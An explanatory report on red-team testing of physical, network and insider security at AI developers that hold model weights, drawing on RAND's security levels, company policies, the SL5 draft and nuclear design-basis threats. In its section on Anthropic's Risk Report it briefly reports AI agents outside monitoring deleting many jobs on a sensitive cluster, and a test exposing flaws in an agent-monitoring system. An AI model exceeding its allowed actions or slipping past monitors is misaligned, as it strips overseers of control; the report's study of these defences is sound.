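# Combined physical, cyber and insider red-team testing at AI facilities that hold dangerous model weights

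## Red-team testing and the facilities that hold model weights

A red team is a group of people authorised to imitate an adversary so that an organisation can see how its defences perform. Banks, government departments and nuclear sites all use some form of red-teaming. Companies that build advanced AI have their own reason to use it, because a thief could copy the model weights they hold and use them immediately. A thief might reach the weights through physical entry, network intrusion or an insider, and a capable one would use all three. A full-spectrum red team may also combine these methods in one test. An insider here is anyone with authorised access who misuses it, whether knowingly, under pressure or because they have been deceived.

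### What the weights are, and why nobody can take them back

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, given suitable hardware and some knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. A thief pays to run the model but not to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, since RAND judges it harder to protect than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

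Weights sit in more places than the phrase "the data centre" suggests. RAND considers five environments:

- the clusters of linked processors on which a developer trains the model;
- the research systems on which staff modify and study trained models;
- the servers that run the model for the developer's own use;
- the servers that run it for the public, often called inference servers;
- the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves.

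Weights can also be stolen from unmonitored copies, such as backups, snapshots left over from training, or a temporary duplicate that a researcher made and forgot. RAND illustrates the danger with a case from outside AI, in which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that was then stolen. For a tester, the facility therefore includes every place where a usable copy exists, since strong security around one copy does little good if another sits on a staff device.

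The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers and guard them there, whereas an important technique can leak through a casual conversation. Keeping the weights on a few servers also gives a red team a definite target.

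Once someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer has almost no remedy, because the thief can make any number of further copies. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, described the defences a developer loses in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). A developer normally monitors how customers use its model, but it cannot do so when the model runs on someone else's machines. The thief can also use a little more training to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. RAND counted one certain and one possible irreversible leak by 2024, each involving a model that was then among the strongest in existence. The press reports behind that count concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

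A stolen model may lose its value as better ones appear. Nevo accepted this argument where the worry is competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still save the thief years. He gave it no weight where the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out. Better defences elsewhere may reduce some of these dangers in the meantime, but a developer cannot plan on that. A developer therefore has to get evidence about its security from red-team tests, because evidence from a real theft would come too late.

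### Audits, penetration tests, red teams and mock assaults

People often use the terms for security checks loosely. An audit compares an organisation's controls with a written list of requirements. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to get past specified controls. It is usually narrower than a red-team test, and the defenders usually know about it. A red-team test gives the team an adversary's goal and some freedom to choose how to reach it. If most staff do not know about the test, the organisation also learns whether anyone notices the intrusion and how they respond. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary team simulates an armed attack on a guarded site.

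If a server room has a badge reader on the door, an auditor checks that the reader exists and that someone reviews its records. A penetration tester checks whether an outsider can get past it. A red team tries to get what is in the room, and may never go near the door if an employee or a network connection offers an easier way. A force-on-force exercise tests whether guards can stop armed attackers from getting inside.

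In practice, these terms overlap. RAND puts red-teaming and penetration testing under a single heading, and the "threat-led penetration test" that financial regulators favour is in substance a red-team test of live systems, with scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers. What the testers may do and who knows about the test are better guides to its type than its name.

AI developers' own use of the term "red-teaming" causes a worse confusion. When a developer says it has red-teamed a model, it usually means that testers tried to draw harmful or unwanted behaviour out of the model. Such testing can be thorough and still reveal nothing about who could steal the weights. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 papers on red-teaming AI models and 69 on red-teaming computer networks, and describes the two communities as working mostly apart. All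 the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the network papers did. None of the AI papers reported on the planning that precedes an engagement or on ordinary software intrusion. These counts cover only published papers, and private security teams may well do more than they publish.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the two practices should merge because attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it counts as AI. Their opponents answer that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and need their own institutions. Part of this dispute doesn't apply to a facility that holds weights, since the goal there is to keep the weights from leaving, regardless of how the model behaves. The two practices still overlap in one area, because some routes to the weights run through the model's public interface. RAND includes these routes in its catalogue.

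### RAND's catalogue of attacks and scale of attackers

Most of the vocabulary that developers and officials now use comes from that catalogue. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national-security agencies, the security industry, AI companies and insider-threat research, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. It listed a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them attested to cases that were not public.

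The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover familiar computer security threats: running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system altogether. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual means of access to data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people. Physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors, and human intelligence has five, so almost a third of the list directly concerns buildings and people. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because each can be an independent path to the weights.

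The experts agreed fairly closely on how feasible the digital attacks were, but their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. In those areas, a developer can rely least on general opinion and learn most from testing its own site. The experts did agree that insiders were a serious risk, and Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris includes a calculation that shows why. If a chief executive is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees who can read the weights, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that somebody leaks is nearly two in three. The 98 per cent is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each employee's honesty is independent of the others'. The result would change if the executive's judgement of character were good or bad across the board. Even so, every added person with full access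 adds risk, however carefully the company chooses them.

RAND then sorted attackers into five "operational capacities" by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The table shows the size of operation that each level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
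| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

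The definitions behind the SL4 and SL5 rows, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, include specialists in human intelligence, physical operations and computer security, so the attacker at those levels is by definition a mixed team. The SL3 definition puts outside gangs and disgruntled employees in one class because defending against either costs about the same, but it describes them as separate actors, even though a gang can bribe an employee and so combine the two.

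The levels are organised expert judgement, and nobody has measured them. RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the relevant attacker, but says only that this could plausibly be claimed of SL5, which it considered out of reach in 2024. Some of its experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system would seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Others have still used or adapted the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel one for research secrets, based on the same five capacities. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 people familiar with security reviews of the two companies used RAND's scale to place both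 at or just below level 3.

Testing gets stricter as the levels rise. SL1 requires only internal reviews, and outside reviews begin at SL2. The SL3 summary separately lists continuous penetration testing, penetration testing of physical access, and advanced red-teaming by an elite external team that covers insider threats. SL4 adds red-teaming of physical security, deliberate attempts to get weights out, and occasional integrity tests of employees. The summaries do not require a single exercise in which the same team moves between building, network and staff, so a developer could meet each of these items with a different contractor in a different month.

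The feasibility scores have a similar gap. RAND's experts rated each vector separately, against an average technology company with ordinary security, and RAND acknowledges that such ratings miss an attacker's ability to combine vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a real campaign will typically combine vectors from different categories, in sequence or in parallel.

### Attacks that crossed the lines

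RAND's appendix of real incidents includes several combined attacks. The best known is Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to press accounts that RAND cites, the planners set up front companies and compromised five suppliers to get one mechanic and the software into the plant. The operation involved companies, a person, a guarded building and an isolated network, so a separate test of any one of them would have shown only part of it.

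In a smaller operation, intruders posing as night cleaners reached the computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office and tried to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Reviewers examining the bank's network from the outside would have had no reason to check the cleaning rota.

In Chicago, robbers broke into a data centre, incapacitated the guard and left with server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The stolen hardware was worth thousands of dollars, but the theft would have been far more serious if the machines had held the weights of a dangerous model.

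None of these attackers was after model weights, and RAND chose its examples to show that each kind of attack happens, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. As a rough guide, almost 12 per cent of the more than 20,000 American data breaches in one public record had some physical element, though RAND warns that the record may define "physical" differently. Physical attacks matter more to a developer whose network is already hard to enter, because a determined thief will then look for a way in through the building or the people in it.

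Rehearsing such a theft at an AI facility raises three practical questions. The first is who should be on the team and who should employ and direct them, since few people are skilled at entering buildings, breaking into networks and testing the loyalty of staff. The second is scope: which attacker to imitate (nuclear regulators define theirs in a written "design basis threat"), which sites, systems and people to include, and how close the team may get to the real weights. The third is why anyone should trust the team, since a successful test will leave a handful of people knowing a working way to steal weights that the owner could never get back.

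## What AI developers and standards say about testing their security

Most of the largest AI developers publish a safety policy, usually with a passage on protecting model weights. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. An outsider can learn from the policies roughly which thieves a company hopes to stop, but it is much harder to find out how the company checks that it can stop them.

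AI companies describe the attackers they defend against in different ways. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses RAND's scale. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI said in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Naming a level or a type of attacker does not commit a company to any particular test. A developer can aim for SL3 without hiring the outside red team that RAND recommends at that level, because RAND did not write its lists as requirements.

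OpenAI has been more specific about testing. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, provides for outside auditors to check its security controls regularly. In March 2025, the company announced that the security firm SpecterOps would run ongoing simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. This is close to what banks call a red-team test, in which an outside team attacks live systems. But all three environments are computer systems, so it is unclear from the announcement whether anyone also tries to enter OpenAI's buildings or recruit its staff.

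### Anthropic's promises to test, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version of a document the company first issued in September 2023. Anthropic keeps a public changelog, so readers can trace what happened to its promises about testing.

The first version of Anthropic's policy described the security the company would need at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of safeguards that it now applies to its stronger models. Anthropic called for penetration testing and for a dedicated security red team with continuing access to designs and code, to support testing for insider threats. In October 2024 it made the requirements less prescriptive but still expected periodic, broadly scoped and independent testing by expert red-teamers. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, having come to regard specific lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid".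 Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about its safety, and which attackers that argument should cover.

The current version, dated July 2026, uses "red-teaming" for attempts to get past a model's safeguards and for checks on Anthropic's methods of auditing a model's behaviour. It names no tests of buildings, networks or staff. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including their security controls, so the older testing may well continue. But if it stopped, nobody outside the company could use the current text to show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

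There is a reasonable case for the change, because a fixed list becomes outdated and a company can satisfy every item on it while missing the way a thief would really get in. A company that has to argue that a given attacker would fail must think about that attacker. But such an argument needs evidence, and when no capable thief is known to have tried a defence, a realistic test is the most direct evidence available. Under the policy, Anthropic can choose how much of this evidence to gather.

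Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target date. The goal concerned safeguards against misuse of the models, the other sense of "red-teaming" that Sinha and colleagues found in the research literature. Its completion does not show whether someone could steal the weights.

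Outsiders examine Anthropic's work mainly by reading documents. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must show an external reviewer the full text when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in Anthropic's governance, can also require a review of all or part of a report. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but not experience in network or physical security. It also commissions an outside check, about once a year, on whether it followed its own procedures. By design, this check does not cover whether the procedures worked.

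Anthropic's closest thing to a public statement on security testing is on its Transparency Hub, a summary of the company's practices updated in July 2026. Anthropic says there that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity measures, that it takes part "periodically" in third-party testing schemes, and that it posts the resulting attestations on a separate site. It also pays outside researchers who report security flaws. An attestation is normally an auditor's statement that an organisation's controls match a written list, so it counts as an audit rather than a red-team test. The summary does not specify how often the third-party testing happens or mention attempts to enter a building.

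### Who is out of scope

Anthropic has narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers, which limits how demanding a test based on it can be. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, having previously excluded only very sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic counted insiders as "sophisticated" if they had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, regardless of skill, so the exclusion covers the people best placed to take the weights.

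Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the harm it feared most from these models was help with making weapons. That harm would require many people to use a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a general method of defeating the safeguards was more likely to make this possible than theft. Second, it argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they barely changed the overall risk.

The first reason is weaker, because a single stolen copy posted online would also put a model without safeguards in many hands. The second is a judgement about probability, and it may be right. Nevo's illustration of fifty well-chosen employees shows how much such a judgement depends on how many people have access and how well the company knows them.

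In the same policy, Anthropic recommends a far stricter standard for the whole industry. It suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could substitute for world-leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. For models that could automate research, it adds that even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, should be unable to use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless its competitors do the same, because a developer that paused development alone to meet them would let companies with weaker protections set the pace of development.

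Anthropic confirmed the narrower scope in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the report's appendix on weight security, the company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, could yet withstand these attackers.

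It also predicts that the problem will get harder because new computing sites come from suppliers whose security varies, attackers' abilities grow faster than defences mature, and theft becomes relatively more attractive as developers block the other ways of extracting a model's abilities. Because security varies between suppliers, testing one site reveals little about the security of a newer site run by a different supplier.

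The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, network separation, and central monitoring. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. This is sensible, because a public list of weak points would help a thief. Readers therefore know that the controls exist and that most have some limitation, but not how any of them performed under attack. An external reviewer could have seen more, but the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of this report.

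The report describes one red-team test in some detail. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The target was a monitoring system, so the test provides no evidence about physical security or staff. It does show that a developer can publish who ran a test, how long it took and its broad outcome without disclosing the details.

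Several incidents in the same report show how a control can fail unnoticed. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked dangerous biology requests did not run for the contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this the most serious matter in the report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught, so the usual reviewers had nothing to look at.

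In another case, AI agents outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic learned of it only from the damage. Separately, contractors at outside suppliers obtained a key that gave them access to models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic closed this access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights.

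None of these failures involved an attempted theft of weights, and a company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet. They matter here because an auditor could have passed the controls involved. The filters and monitoring existed, but somebody had to test them where staff and contractors actually worked to find out that they were not running.

### RAND's testing recommendations as a yardstick

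Readers can use RAND's recommendations to judge how much of this amounts to testing. The table compares them with what Anthropic has made public. Each RAND level adds to the ones before it.

| Level | Testing that RAND recommends | Closest public counterpart at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Internal security reviews | Regular internal reviews of likely attackers and their methods |
| SL2 | Reviews by outsiders | Independent assessors, with attestations posted online |
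| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing; penetration testing of physical access; advanced red-teaming by an elite external team, including insider threats | "Periodic" third-party testing, rewards for reported flaws, and METR's three-week test of agent monitoring; the policy names no physical or insider test |
| SL4 | Red-teaming of physical security; deliberate attempts to get weights out; occasional integrity tests of employees | The policy names none |

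The gaps in the right-hand column may reflect discretion more than neglect. A company has good reason not to announce that it tests its guards or its employees' honesty, and RAND does not ask for publication. The public record covers the first two rows of the table reasonably well, has less on the third, and does not indicate either way on the fourth. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own statements to know whether it has tested its buildings or its staff, and the company has said little about either.

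### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* published ratings that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) kept "at or just below", but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) placed both companies below the level. The difference matters to anyone who reads SL3 as the level needed to stop a criminal gang.

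Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council staff and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, was harsher. Faisal quotes her as saying that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level well short of what it takes to stop a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk and that the government should require them to do more. RAND thanked Neuberger among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report, so she knows RAND's scale well but is not an independent judge of whether it is the right one.

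Anthropic disputed how the article characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If so, the objection has merit, because an outside assessor cannot see whether an alarm goes off or whether anyone responds. It can only compare a company's published controls with the scale and interview people who know the company. It could rate a company too low because the company never mentions some strong defences, or too high because defences that look good on paper have stopped working unnoticed, as the biology filters had.

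The objection, however, concerns only whether Anthropic has reached SL3, because the company had already conceded in August that it could not stop the most capable states. RAND's definition of SL3 includes insiders with real access, whom Anthropic had put out of scope. Anthropic's own statement is therefore enough to show that it falls short of SL3 on that point, without an inspection of its systems. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier described leading AI companies in general as broadly equivalent to SL3, so the rating was not a surprise.

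The reviewers made their rating without access, and no results were published to support the denial. A red-team test by a team with proper access would settle more of this argument than another desk review. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the reviewers knew of any such test, or whether the companies had offered them the results of one.

### The SL5 draft and the missing family of controls

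The most detailed public proposal for reaching SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its introductory page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says this is urgent because, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

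Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. They thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft is meant to defend against the largest operations that a leading state could mount. It would put development on a network with no outside connections and keep the weights in smaller enclosures within that network, each in a single building. Only approved software could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if the other defences failed.

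Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains for federal agencies. An overlay is written for organisations that already follow a baseline, a standard selection of controls from the catalogue, and lists only what to add or change. The draft changes ten of the catalogue's twenty families of controls, including access control, personnel security, physical protection and the supply chain.

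The family called "Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring" is not among the ten, and it contains the catalogue's main rules on testing. Its control CA-8 tells an organisation to carry out penetration tests on systems it chooses and at intervals it sets. Three optional additions, which NIST calls enhancements, make the control stricter:

- CA-8(1) brings in an independent tester.
- CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises that simulate real adversaries, which can include deceiving staff as well as attacking machines.
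- CA-8(3) extends testing to the building, with announced or unannounced attempts to get past the controls at its entrances.

The SL5 draft, which covers the highest level of AI security, has no chapter on penetration testing. It is written as an overlay on existing baselines, however, and an overlay leaves a baseline's requirements in place unless it explicitly removes them. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to map the draft to several of these, including FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for ordinary cloud services. NIST's own high baseline requires penetration testing (CA-8) by an independent tester, and FedRAMP High adds red-team exercises. An organisation that started from either baseline would therefore still have to carry out penetration tests.

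NIST did not put facility testing, CA-8(3), in any of its three baselines, so it doesn't carry over automatically with the rest. An organisation would have to select it, or one of the other frameworks would have to include it. The March draft therefore leaves a gap in physical testing, even though its requirements for the building itself are severe. Even if an organisation adopted all three enhancements, separate contractors could still run separate tests, as RAND's lists also allow.

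The omission is probably a matter of timing. Thiergart and colleagues gave priority to requirements that take years to prepare, such as construction and custom hardware, whereas a developer can arrange a penetration test in months. They expect to revise the draft substantially. But testing at this level also takes a long time to prepare. A team trusted to attack an SL5 site would presumably need vetting as thorough as that of the site's own staff, so a company that planned to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to do so would have to start looking for testers before it made that decision.

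The draft's rules for buildings also make independent testing more important. They come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive classified information. Under the original directive a government official accredits the room, but in the SL5 version the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does so. A private company may have no practical alternative at present, since no public body accredits AI sites. But the person who certifies the building then works for the organisation that paid for it, so a test by outsiders would be one of the few checks on that person's judgement.

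### What the law requires

Governments have begun to regulate weight security, so far mainly by making developers write down what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law does not require penetration tests or red-team tests, or set a level of security that developers must reach.

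SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that included an annual test of its buildings in its framework would have to carry it out, and could face a civil penalty for falsely saying it had. This also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave the test out. To comply with the law, Anthropic wrote a separate document in December 2025, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers protecting weights and responding to incidents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. When Anthropic explained the compliance framework, it also made proposals for transparency laws, which centre on disclosure: published frameworks, reports on each new model and protection for whistleblowers.

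New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not prescribe a security test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its "physical infrastructure". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to state which attackers their defences should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's security measures also include independent external reviews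 and red-teaming, so it comes closer than either American law to requiring security tests.

Even so, a signatory may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives, and the code does not require an exercise that tests the building, the network and the staff together. A developer also chooses which attackers to consider beyond the required minimum, so it can decide whether its testers imitate a foreign intelligence service or only a criminal gang.

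## Choosing the adversary and setting the scope

An AI developer mostly decides for itself which attacker its red team will imitate. For a nuclear power plant, a public authority makes that decision by issuing a design basis threat, a written description of the adversary that the site must be able to defeat, and inspectors test the site against it. Banks rely more on current intelligence about real attackers, which yields new scenarios for each test. A company that guards model weights can borrow from both methods, but it would need to adapt each one.

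### How nuclear regulators describe the attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil nuclear plants and writes the design basis threats for them. According to the NRC, design basis threats have been part of its regulations since 1979. The fullest public guide to the method is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote as voluntary guidance for governments.

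Under the guide, intelligence services, police, the nuclear regulator and other bodies first assess every credible threat to the country's nuclear sites. A lead authority then turns this assessment into a design basis threat. It discards adversaries who lack the ability or the motive to do serious harm, groups the rest into types, adjusts the types for cost and other policy reasons, and fits them to the particular site. Operators comment on cost and practicality, but the authority makes the final decision.

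The IAEA warns officials not to discard an adversary because a site's existing defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove any defence that the design basis threat did not require. It also advises them to describe attackers who could really exist, rather than simply combining the worst traits of several groups.

The IAEA's model threat is a form on which an official records whether the attackers want to steal or sabotage, how many there are, how much money they have, whether they are willing to kill or die, and which weapons, tools and routes they can use. Another part covers their computer skills, persistence and influence over suppliers. Both parts also cover inside help, with room to state whether the insider is, for example, a guard, a maintenance worker or a system administrator. An official can therefore use the form to describe an attacker who combines physical, cyber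 and insider methods, which is the kind a full-spectrum red team would imitate.

The public American version, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes (as of July 2026) well-trained attackers who are willing to die, working in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. They may have active inside help, passive inside help (someone who only provides information), or both. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but gives no numbers. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that the specifics are in separate documents, which are closed to the public because they contain classified and other protected information. An AI developer could likewise publish the kind of attacker it expects and keep the details of numbers and tools for its defenders and testers.

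NRC staff normally report on new threats twice a year, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, or sooner after a serious event. The threat that plants must defend against changes less often. In the 1990s, American plants had to defend against three attackers and one insider who supplied information but took no part in the attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, and raised the number of attackers in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It revised the public regulation in 2007. The assumed attackers could now work in several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

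### Who decides what is reasonable

Every design basis threat has an upper limit. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the NRC set its limit in 2003 at the most serious attack that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to repel under existing law, so the limit depends on the guards as well as the attackers. Nuclear plants also don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States". That exemption dates from 1967, when officials were thinking of a possible Cuban attack on Florida.

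The GAO audit shows how such a limit comes about. In January 2003, NRC staff sent the nuclear industry a draft threat description. The industry's trade body objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one weapon would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped some of the weapons, but kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners later removed that weapon and allowed plants to reduce the likelihood of a violent insider through a programme of staff checks.

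NRC officials said that these changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of what was practical. GAO criticised the NRC for having the same staff assess the threat and hear the industry's objections at the same time, which made it look as if cost had shaped the analysis, though GAO did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably face. An AI company that defines its own threat runs a greater risk that cost will shape the analysis, or appear to, because it both employs the analysts and pays for the defences. It can at least keep threat analysis separate from spending decisions and record which attackers it removed because of cost.

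The US Department of Energy requires its nuclear weapons sites to defend against a stronger threat than the NRC requires of power plants, mainly because the theft of a weapon would be much worse. NRC officials gave as another reason that a thief has to get past a site's security both on the way in and on the way out, whereas a saboteur who is ready to die only has to get in. Someone stealing weights also has to get a copy out, so a test should record separately whether the red team reached the weights and whether it could have removed a copy.

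### Scenarios from intelligence, and what AI developers can use

In the threat-led penetration tests that financial regulators use, the adversary is chosen separately for each test. Intelligence specialists study which groups attack institutions of that kind and what those groups want, and the red team builds its scenarios from their report. The scenarios can therefore keep up with real criminals, which a threat written into regulation cannot do. However, a fixed threat lets a regulator compare one site with another, or a site's results with those from three years earlier.

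The bankers' method also needs attackers to study. Banks face many, but AI developers know of few attempts to steal weights. The NRC had a similar problem: GAO found very little intelligence on threats specific to nuclear plants. NRC staff based their assumed number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells worldwide, and judged that several cells would not necessarily converge on one plant. The IAEA advises officials to consider credible abilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated, because defences designed only for known threats may fail against later ones.

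A developer could therefore use RAND's scale to fix the attacker's size, time and money, and use current intelligence to choose the scenarios. The scale would still leave many blanks on the IAEA's form, including whether the attackers are armed and how many insiders help them. The developer would have to fill those in itself and keep the answers the same from one test to the next.

Under the IAEA's nuclear security guide, the state takes the main responsibility for attackers above the limit, and the operator assists. AI security has no equivalent arrangement. Anthropic set the kind of limit that the NRC's commissioners set when it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states from its ASL-3 standard. But the laws in California, New York and the EU do not make any public body responsible for stopping the attackers that a developer has excluded.

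### The SL5 attacker and the loan of access

The SL5 draft describes the most demanding adversary in any public AI standard. Thiergart and colleagues describe operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public, up to $1 billion, state-level infrastructure, and access that a government has built up over decades. The draft mainly concerns a company close to fully automating its AI research, which a rival state would have strong reasons to rob or sabotage.

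No commercial team can reproduce this attacker. If a large test employed ten people for twelve weeks, it would take 120 person-weeks. A thousand people working for three years would put in about 156,000, or 1,300 times as much. A bigger budget would not be enough, because a state can also intercept communications and give its agents legal protection, which a security company cannot lawfully do. Testers also cannot imitate techniques known only to a few agencies. Even the SL4 attacker, with 100 people for a year, is more than 40 times the size of the test, and RAND judged that the leading states could mount operations on that scale more than 100 times a year.

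The usual compromise is to give the testers something that a stronger attacker would have obtained, such as an ordinary employee's account, a building pass, floor plans or the design documents for a network. The NRC does something similar in its mock assaults. According to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, inspectors plan the attacks using the plant's security plans and earlier inspection reports, which a real attacker would have to steal or do without.

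Granting access changes what the test can prove. Let A be the event that an attacker obtains the access, and T the event that it goes on to take the weights. The chance of theft by this route is

P(A and T) = P(A) × P(T given A).

A test that starts with access already granted provides evidence only about the attacker's chance of reaching the weights from that point. Suppose a gang has a one-in-five chance of obtaining an employee's account, and then an even chance of reaching the weights. Its overall chance is one in ten. A leading state might be almost certain to obtain the account, so its overall chance would be about one in two even if it were no better than the gang at the second stage. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same test result can be tolerable if the expected attacker is a gang and alarming if it is a leading state.

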